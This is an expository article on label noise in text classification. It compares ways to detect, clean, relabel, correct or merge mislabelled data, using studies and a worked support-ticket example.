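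More recent data also suggest that errors depend more on the item than on the annotator. Chew and colleagues analysed 500 sentence pairs that four annotators had labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Measured against the consensus label, the chance of an error varied much more between items than between annotators. In their full model, a typical annotator had about a 6% chance of error on an unambiguous item and 35% on an ambiguous one. Some of this difference arises because they identified ambiguous items partly from the annotations themselves.

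### When the minority is not wrong

Chew and colleagues then redefined an error as a label that its own annotator later rejected. Two months after the first round, the annotators had judged all the labels and explanations again, including their own, without knowing who had written them. By this definition, the odds of an error on ambiguous items were about two thirds of the odds on other items. The annotators had disagreed with one another on the ambiguous items, but they mostly stood by their own labels.

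A transition matrix needs one correct label per text, but Aroyo and Welty argued in 2015 that disagreement is often legitimate. Plank introduced the term "human label variation" for such disagreement in 2022. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, separate it from errors such as a misclick or a misread instruction. Better training and clearer guidelines can reduce these errors but can't remove real differences of opinion, which Xu and colleagues think should be kept.

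In one of their examples, 100 people labelled a pair of sentences. The first says that technological advances generally come in waves, and the second says that advances in electronics do. "Entailment" was chosen by 82 people, "neutral" by 17 and "contradiction" by one. The answer depends on whether a general statement about technology has to hold for electronics. A transition matrix would record 18% wrong labels, nearly all of them moved from "entailment" to "neutral", which looks exactly like a fixed mapping. But the 17 people chose "neutral" because they read the first sentence more strictly, not because they were confused.

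Such cases may be common in some kinds of data. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis of two datasets in which people compared chatbot answers. Annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were pure annotation errors.

Keeping every label preserves careless labels along with thoughtful ones. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) try to separate the two in *NUTMEG*. Their model gives each item one true label for each group of annotators, such as an age or gender group. An annotator either reports the group's label or "spams", choosing a label by personal habit regardless of the item. The model assigns a higher probability to spam when one member departs from the rest of the group, but treats the difference as real when the group as a whole departs from the majority.

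In simulations with 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group, the new model recovered most of the minority's labels. Majority voting and Dawid and Skene's method did worse the more often the groups disagreed. Both methods also make minority annotators look incompetent. The new model's estimates of each annotator's reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for a similar model that assumes one truth for everybody.

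The method needs enough labels from each group. Five labels per item were enough for 92% accuracy on the minority's opinions when the minority made up 30% of the annotators, but even 15 were not enough when it made up 10%.

The benefit was mixed on real data. Ivey and colleagues trained classifiers with a separate output for each demographic group and compared the predictions with labels from new annotators in those groups. Their method beat the alternatives for politeness but made no significant difference for offensiveness. They suggest that opinions about offensiveness in this dataset didn't differ by demographic group. The model assumes that members of a group agree whenever they are paying attention, so it can't represent differences within a group.

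In practice, though, a deployed classifier usually has to choose one label. A ticket, for example, goes to one department first, even if annotators disagreed about where it belonged. Ivey and colleagues acknowledge that most language classifiers still output a single label, and suggest that developers could train separate models for separate populations. Xu and colleagues compare this constraint to that of a court, which must issue one ruling but can publish the dissenting opinions with it.

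The reply is right about the output, but it doesn't establish which label is correct. For support tickets, the company can decide that. If it decides that billing handles every disputed charge, "account" is the wrong label for the complaint about the closed account, however sensible the annotator's reasons. It is fair to call later departures from that rule noise. Nobody has the same authority to decide what is offensive, so assigning a single label means choosing whose judgement counts. In a matrix calculated from that choice, the other group's opinions count as errors.

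Chew and colleagues propose a test for datasets that fall between these cases. Annotators judge whether one another's labels are valid, and a statistical model divides the variation in their judgments among the items, the people who chose the labels, the judges, and particular pairs of people. If most of the variation lies between items, it is reasonable to assume a single shared truth. If it lies between people or pairs, the annotators probably have different ideas of what is correct.

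### What a mapping still describes well

The matrix correctly gives the number and direction of errors even when they depend on the text. In both columns of the opening example, an expert who checks a random sample of billing tickets will find that 20% are labeled "account". The matrix is misleading only when someone uses it to predict or reverse the damage.

A class-to-class mapping also describes the overuse of a label, provided that each annotator has a separate matrix. One news annotator recognised 93% of the Business articles, but only 53% of the articles they labelled "Business" belonged there. The same annotator found 25% of the Sci/Tech articles and never used that label wrongly. Another annotator with similar trouble tended to put such borderline articles in World. A single row can express each annotator's habit, but the average of their matrices would show a split between Business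 and World that neither of them has.

A misread guideline can fit a mapping exactly if the classes are fine enough. When annotators follow the rule that any mention of an account means "account", the company can split billing into two rows:

| True class | Labelled billing | Labelled account |
|---|---|---|
| Billing, no mention of an account | 1 | 0 |
| Billing, mentions an account | 0 | 1 |

Every ticket within a row now has the same chance of a wrong label, as the matrix requires. Every ticket in the second row is labelled as an account ticket, so the labels alone can't separate these tickets from real account tickets. To draw up the table, the company has to know the rule, which it can find only by reading the mislabelled tickets.

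## Cleaning labels under each kind of noise

Rereading all 3,000 tickets would find every wrong label but cost about as much as labelling them a second time. Most cleaning methods instead train a classifier on the existing labels and use it to pick out suspicious ones, which the company can then delete, replace or pass to an expert. Klie, Webber and Gurevych (2022), in *Annotation Error Detection*, reimplemented 18 detection methods for text. Some methods classify each label as right or wrong, and others rank labels from most to least suspicious.

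Most of these methods flag labels that are unusual for texts of their kind. Scattered errors are nearly always unusual. Wrong labels from a fixed mapping are less unusual, and once the mapping affects more than half of a class, the correct label becomes the unusual one.

### Ranking labels by loss

The company ranks its labels by training a classifier and sorting the tickets by loss, which is high when the classifier gives a ticket's label a low probability. The losses must come from a classifier that did not train on those tickets, because a memorised label has a loss near zero. The company can split the tickets into five parts, train on four, compute losses on the fifth, and repeat until every ticket has a loss. An expert then reads the tickets, starting with the highest loss.

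Chong and colleagues ranked labels this way using the average probabilities from three fine-tuned DeBERTa models. Their main score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of real errors among the labels checked so far, averaged over the list. A random order would score close to the noise rate.

| Source of the wrong labels | Share of labels wrong | Score | Errors found by checking as many labels as there are errors |
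|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged tweets, mostly errors of single workers | 5% | 0.68 | 66% |
| Sentence pairs, mostly labels chosen by a minority | 5% | 0.61 | 46% |
| Tagged tweets, errors of the crowd majority | 20.5% | 0.48 | 48% |

The ranking found 13 times as many of the single workers' errors as random checking would have, but only 2.3 times as many of the crowd's shared errors. The second figure is well below five times, the most any ranking could have achieved at the shared errors' noise rate.

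Chong and colleagues also tested the effect of correcting labels. They trained 40 models on noisy labels, chose one by its accuracy on a validation set, and measured its accuracy on a test set. Then they corrected the most suspicious labels in the validation and test sets, but not in the training set, and chose a model again.

| Data | Measured accuracy, before and after correction | True accuracy, before and after correction |
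|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 5% wrong | 90.1%, 95.1% | 94.2%, 95.1% |
| Tagged tweets, 5% wrong | 89.3%, 92.9% | 92.8%, 93.0% |
| Tagged tweets, crowd majority, 20.5% wrong | 89.3%, 88.5% | 82.0%, 82.0% |

In the first two rows, the correction brought measured accuracy close to true accuracy. With the crowd majority's errors, measured accuracy stayed more than six points too high and true accuracy didn't change. Even with perfect validation labels, the selected model had a true accuracy of only 82.1%, because all 40 models had learned from the same crowd labels. Cleaning the validation and test labels can improve the choice among trained models, but it can't remove what the models have already learned from a mapping.

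### Confident learning

Confident learning tries to estimate each text's true class. For each label, it sets a threshold equal to the average probability the classifier gives that label on texts that carry it. It assigns each text to the class whose probability reaches that class's threshold, or to the most probable such class if there are several. If the assigned class differs from the text's label, the method counts a label error. It leaves texts that reach no threshold out of the count.

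Separate thresholds for each class can help when annotators mislabel several classes as the same one, even if they mislabel more than half of the tickets in those classes. Suppose annotators label 60% of billing and technical tickets "account", and all the tickets are clear. The classifier gives a billing ticket a probability of 0.4 for billing and 0.6 for account, and gives an account ticket 1.0 for account. The threshold is 0.4 for billing and 0.78 for account, because only 1,000 of the 2,200 tickets labelled "account" are real account tickets. A billing ticket meets only the billing threshold, so confident learning assigns it correctly, although "account" is its more probable label.

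This is a best case, because real probabilities scatter around 0.4, so about half of the billing tickets would miss the threshold and stay uncounted. With a one-to-one mapping at 60%, the method fails completely. All three thresholds are then 0.52, and a billing ticket gets a probability of 0.4 for billing and 0.6 for technical, so confident learning assigns it to technical.

The published comparisons don't test this possible advantage, and they are mostly unfavourable. Chong and colleagues found that confident learning scored only 0.30 on the single workers' errors, against 0.68 for ranking by loss, but it used the probabilities of a much weaker classifier. When they applied it to the same three DeBERTa models, it also scored 0.68, so the quality of the classifier mattered far more than the choice between the two methods.

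*AQuA* (Goswami, Sanil and colleagues, 2023) compared four detectors on several kinds of data, including film reviews and tweets, at noise levels of 2%, 10% and 40%. Confident learning ranked last. Over all the datasets, the detectors performed better on uniform and asymmetric flips than on class-dependent or input-dependent noise.

However, the scores in this benchmark are hard to interpret. They weight performance on correct and wrong labels by the number of each, so a detector that flagged nothing would average about 76% over the three noise levels. Under uniform flips, the best detector scored only slightly higher, with 78.5% on the film reviews and 77.7% on the tweets. Confident learning scored 58% and 59%, presumably because it flagged many correct labels. The order of difficulty isn't stable either, since on the film reviews all four detectors did best with class-dependent noise.

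### When a filter deletes the correct labels

The simplest way to handle a suspicious label is to delete the example. Retagging, a filter that Klie and colleagues tested, flags every label that differs from the classifier's prediction. The table shows what happens if the company deletes every flagged example from its 1,000 billing tickets, assuming every ticket is clear.

| Wrong labels on billing tickets | Loss of a correct label | Loss of a wrong label | Deleted | Left |
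|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, all "account" | 0.51 | 0.92 | 400 wrong | 600 correct |
| 60%, all "account" | 0.92 | 0.51 | 400 correct | 600 wrong |
| 60%, half to each other department | 0.92 | 1.20 | 600 wrong | 400 correct |

The filter raises the noise rate among billing tickets from 60% to 100% with the 60% mapping, but removes all the errors when the same number are scattered.

On ambiguous texts, a mapping well below 50% can make the filter fail. Suppose annotators label 30% of billing tickets "account" and make no other mistakes. For the ticket about the closed account, the probability of the label "billing" drops from 0.55 to about 0.39, and that of "account" rises to about 0.58. Retagging therefore deletes every such ticket labeled "billing". Those labels are all correct, because annotators never label another department's tickets "billing". Retagging keeps the tickets labeled "account",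 although 29% of those labels are wrong.

Deleting every mislabelled example only partly undoes a mapping. If the company deletes exactly the 300 mislabelled billing tickets, it keeps 700 billing tickets and 1,000 account tickets, so the classifier learns that billing is rarer than it is. The boundary between these two departments then falls at a billing probability of 0.588, compared with 0.714 before deletion and 0.5 with correct labels. The company can remove the rest of the shift by weighting each remaining billing ticket by 1/0.7, or avoid it by correcting the labels instead of deleting the tickets. Uniform flips in equally large classes don't cause this problem, since deletion shrinks every class by the same share.

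In *Handling Realistic Label Noise in BERT Text Classification*, Agro and Aldarmaki tested deletion on news headlines labelled by keyword rules. They trained BERT on part of the data, deleted held-out examples with a high loss, and trained a new classifier on the rest.

| Headlines | Wrong labels before | Wrong labels after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yorùbá, seven classes | 33% | 31% | 64.7% | 62.2% |
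| Hausa, five classes | 50% | 47% | 47.0% | 47.2% |

The filter removed correct and wrong labels alike, so the noise rate hardly changed. Part of the reason may be the cut-off, which Agro and Aldarmaki chose from losses between 6 and 8. A loss of 6 means the classifier gave the label a probability of 0.25%. A keyword rule repeats its errors on similar headlines, and a wrong label that appears on 1% of similar texts has an expected loss of about 4.6, which is below the cut-off. They compared cut-offs by accuracy on noisy validation labels, which can favour a classifier that repeats the rule's mistakes.

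Results were also mixed for errors based on people's labels. On tagged tweets with 10% wrong labels, deletion lowered accuracy from 82.1% to 80.9%, and at 20% and 30% it hardly changed accuracy. On sentence pairs, it raised accuracy by 0.2 to 1.0 points. Goswami and colleagues likewise found that deleting the labels flagged by the three better detectors made no significant difference to the final classifiers.

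Agro and Aldarmaki got better results on the headlines by training two classifiers that share an encoder and learn only from examples on which both agree. This raised accuracy by 3.4 points on the Yorùbá headlines and 2.3 on the Hausa ones, but lowered it slightly on the tweets and sentence pairs. Agro and Aldarmaki suggest using error detection to choose labels for people to correct, instead of deleting examples automatically.

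Results for labelled examples in a prompt are similar. Bodner found that a missing example does less harm than a wrong one, which supports deleting doubtful examples when a person identifies them. But when Bodner dropped every pool example whose label didn't match the model's prediction, accuracy was 80.0%, compared with 80.2% without the deletion. When 30% of a pool's examples were relabelled as similar classes, four of six other decision models did 7.5 to 27.9 points worse than with no examples, so deleting the whole pool would have been better for those four.

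### Relabelling with a model

Replacing suspicious labels keeps the texts but requires a source of better labels. A classifier trained on the noisy labels usually corrects scattered errors by replacing them with the common pattern. It is a poor source of corrections when annotators systematically replaced one label with another, because it learns that mapping and applies it even to tickets they labelled correctly. With the 60% mapping, it would relabel as "account" the 400 billing tickets that still had correct labels.

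A language model from outside the project has not learned from these annotators. In Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, two such models relabelled SemCor, a standard collection of texts in which people had marked the dictionary sense of 226,036 words. GPT-5.5 did this for $866 and the open model Gemma 4 31B for $155. Each disagreed with more than 21% of the original labels. Philippov and colleagues then retrained three older classifiers on the new labels without changing anything else, and tested them on human labels that the relabelling had not touched:

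| Classifier | Original training labels | GPT-5.5's labels | Gemma's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEM | 77.7% | 81.1% | 79.8% |
| ESCHER | 79.6% | 82.4% | 81.6% |
| ConSeC | 81.6% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

The gains were larger on a version of the test set in which people had corrected many errors, at 5.3 to 6.2 points for GPT-5.5's labels.

The original errors seem to have resembled a many-to-one mapping, in which examples of a word's rarer senses were labelled with its first dictionary sense, usually the most common one. After GPT-5.5's relabelling, the share of first-sense labels fell from 73.7% to 68.1%. Accuracy rose by 11.7 to 17.6 points on test words where another sense was correct, and fell by 0.5 to 3.3 points where the first sense was correct. This pattern is expected when a class stops receiving examples that belong to other classes.

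The language model evidently didn't reproduce all of the annotators' confusion on this task, since the retrained classifiers agreed better with independent human labels. For each part of speech, GPT-5.5's labels also differed from SemCor's at nearly the same rate as Gemma's did, which Philippov and colleagues take as a sign that the problem lies in the corpus. But two models with a common bias could also produce similar rates, and the researchers acknowledge that different model families may share biases.

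Language models were less reliable on other tasks. Kohli's nine language models made many of the same mistakes on sentence pairs, and several models overused the label "sexist" for Arabic comments. Relabelling those comments with such a model would have replaced the annotators' labels with ones that reflected the model's own bias.

A cautious company can fix more label errors when the annotators' errors overlap less with the language model's. Suppose annotators mislabel 300 of 1,000 billing tickets as "account", the model makes the same mistake on 100, and an expert settles every disagreement. Any ticket that both mislabel stays wrong, because the expert reviews only disagreements.

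| Overlap of the errors | Tickets for the expert | Wrong labels left |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 340 | 30 |
| All the model's errors are also the annotators' | 200 | 100 |

Shared confusion produces fewer disagreements between the annotators and the model, so it looks less harmful than random error even though it is worse. Replacing all the labels with the model's would leave 100 errors in both cases. The expert therefore also needs to check a random sample of the tickets on which the annotators and the model agree.

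### Correcting the loss with the transition matrix

Loss correction leaves the labels as they are and changes how training uses them. The classifier estimates the probability pᵢ of each true department, and training passes these estimates through T before comparing them with the given label j:

corrected loss = −ln(Σᵢ T_ij pᵢ)

Suppose the classifier is almost certain that a ticket belongs to billing, but the ticket is labelled "account". The ordinary loss is very large, so training pushes the classifier towards "account". If T gives billing tickets a 30% chance of being labelled "account", the corrected loss is only about −ln 0.3 = 1.2. Over many similar tickets, 70% of them labelled "billing", the average corrected loss is lowest when the classifier remains certain of billing.

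This method works well when labeling errors follow a fixed mapping between classes and affect texts at random within each class. It helps little with uniform flips, which don't move the decision boundary, and it can undo only part of the damage from errors that depend on the text.

It also needs a good estimate of T, because correcting too much can be worse than not correcting at all. If 10% of billing examples are actually labeled account, an uncorrected classifier places the boundary between the two classes at a billing probability of 0.556, when the correct value is 0.5. A company that believes the rate is 30% would move the boundary to 0.389, which is too low and twice as far from the correct value.

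Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021), in *Clean or Annotate*, learned T together with the classifier. Averaged over three models, this correction gave 81.2% accuracy on offensive language and 58.8% on sentence pairs, compared with 81.5% and 58.7% for ordinary training. There was little to gain, since training on the reference labels gave only 82.0% and 59.6%. A different method, which adds a noise layer initialized as if the labels had no errors, reached 81.8% and 59.2%.

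### Spending a budget on votes or on review

The company may instead pay for more labels. Suppose it has ten classes of 1,000 texts each, and 900 of the 10,000 labels are wrong. With a many-to-one mapping, annotators give 30% of the texts in each of three classes the label of a fourth. That label then appears on 1,900 texts, including all 900 errors, so an expert who reviews those texts finds every error. With uniform flips, the errors are spread over all ten labels, and reviewing 1,900 random texts finds about 171 of them.

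The table compares these reviews with other ways of spending money. It assumes that the texts are clear, the expert is always right, and the classifier has learned the common patterns without memorising individual errors. In the last column, the mapping follows a rule that every annotator applies and the classifier can learn from the text, such as "any message that mentions an account".

| Wrong labels left out of 900 | Uniform flips | Mapping, random texts | Mapping, rule in the text |
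|---|---|---|---|
| Two more votes on every text, 20,000 labels | about 163 | about 648 | 900 |
| Expert reviews 1,900 random texts | about 729 | about 729 | about 729 |
| Expert reviews the 1,900 texts with the highest loss | about 0 | about 0 | up to 900 |
| Expert reviews all 1,900 texts with the receiving label | no such label | 0 | 0 |

Under the mapping, a majority vote of three annotators lowers the error rate in the affected classes only from 30% to 21.6%, even if the annotators err independently. If they all follow the same faulty rule, voting changes nothing. Ranking examples by loss also fails in that case, because the classifier has learned to predict the wrong label.

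Reviewing the texts under the label that receives the errors works for both mappings, but the company has to know which label that is. An expert who first checks 100 random texts will find about nine errors. Under either mapping, these errors all carry the same label instead of being spread over several, as uniform errors are.

Human errors usually mix the two kinds. If half of the 900 errors follow the mapping and half are uniform, about 1,450 texts carry the receiving label, and about 495 of them are mislabeled. By reading another 450 texts at random, the expert would find about 21 more errors, for a total of 516. The advantage also shrinks if the receiving class is large. If it had 10,000 texts of its own, the expert would have to read 10,900 to find the 900 errors.

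Chen and colleagues compared collecting more votes per text with labelling more texts, using 12,000 labels in each case. One label on each of 12,000 texts gave 81.5% on offensive language and 58.7% on sentence pairs. Three votes on each of 4,000 texts gave 80.4% and 56.9%, so cleaner labels didn't make up for having a third as many texts. They also labelled 10,000 texts once and used the remaining 2,000 labels for two extra votes on each of the 1,000 texts with the highest loss, which gave 81.6% and 59.1%. The extra votes came from the same pool of labels as the original ones, and some of the reference labels were majority votes, so an error that most of the crowd shared would have counted as correct.

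A small random audit recovers only a small part of the loss. When 30% of Bodner's example pool had wrong labels from similar classes, checking a random tenth of the pool recovered 0.7 of the 7.0 points that Jev had lost. Checking the tenth that the program retrieved most often recovered 1.0 point, but the difference between the two results could be due to chance.

People who check labels also have to read carefully. Northcutt and colleagues had crowd workers check film and product reviews with suspect labels, and Chong and colleagues calculated that those workers spent an average of at most five seconds per text. On a sample of 100 texts, the workers agreed with experts on 52. When Chong and colleagues repeated the check with an entrance test, hidden questions with known answers, limits on workers' location and a target wage of $10 an hour, the number rose to 72.

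Philippov and colleagues used a stricter review to correct the standard test set for word senses. They used a panel of models and prompts to identify contested words, and three professional lexicographers judged each one independently. They changed a label only if at least two of the lexicographers agreed. In total, they changed 211 labels and removed 56 words that had no acceptable answer, which left 4,861 words in the test set. To look for missed errors, they compared the unreviewed labels with the answers of five model families outside the panel. All five agreed on a different answer for only 16 of 4,554 labels. This suggests that few errors that models can recognise remain, but the check would miss any error that the models share with the annotators.

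### Rewriting the guideline

If the errors come from a faulty rule, the easiest lasting fix is to change the rule. The company might replace "any message that mentions the customer's account" with "messages about logging in, closing an account or changing its details; disputed charges go to billing". This stops the rule from causing the same errors in new labels, including those from a language model given the revised guideline, but it doesn't reduce annotators' random errors.

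The old labels still need correcting. Because the company knows the rule, it can search for tickets that use the word "account" and carry that label, and have annotators relabel only those under the new guideline. The annotators then don't have to review genuine login problems that never use the word.

A small test can show whether the new wording works. An expert selects billing tickets of the kind that annotators used to mislabel, and annotators label them under the new guideline. If they label nine tickets without a mistake, an error rate of 30% or more is unlikely, since it would produce that result at most 4% of the time. Ruling out a rate of 5% in the same way takes 59 tickets without a mistake.

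Klie and colleagues list options for ambiguous texts that include changing the guideline, correcting the labels, removing the texts and training on soft labels. Changing the guideline suits support tickets because the company has the authority to decide where each ticket belongs.

### Merging classes

The last option is to merge classes that annotators can't reliably tell apart. In the budget example, merging the receiving class with the three classes that lose labels to it removes all 900 mapped errors without any review. If the 900 errors were uniform flips, the same merge would remove only 120 of them, because most would involve other classes.

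Merging only some of the confused classes helps less. If annotators label 30% of billing tickets and 30% of technical tickets as "account", merging billing with account removes 300 of the 600 errors but leaves the 300 mislabeled technical tickets.

Merging similar labels almost always raises accuracy because the classifier has fewer options to confuse, so a better test of merging is whether label errors matter less afterwards. Philippov and colleagues scored the same GPT-5.5 answers against the original test labels and against corrected ones. With fine dictionary senses, correcting the labels raised accuracy by 10.2 points, from 85.4% to 95.6%. After they merged similar senses, the same corrections raised it by only 4.0 points, from 94.7% to 98.7%. Many of the label errors were therefore between senses that they had merged. The gain from correction shrank by almost the same amount for Gemini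 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5, which were not used to choose labels for review.

The lexicographers also agreed with each other more often on the merged senses. On the hard words, their Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two annotators) was only 0.537 for the fine senses, so even professionals found the original distinctions difficult.

Merging two classes makes sense if nobody needs to tell them apart. A company loses nothing by merging its billing and account classes if the same support desk handles both. If separate teams handle them, the company can train one classifier with the merged class and a second, on a smaller set of expert labels, to split that class into billing and account.
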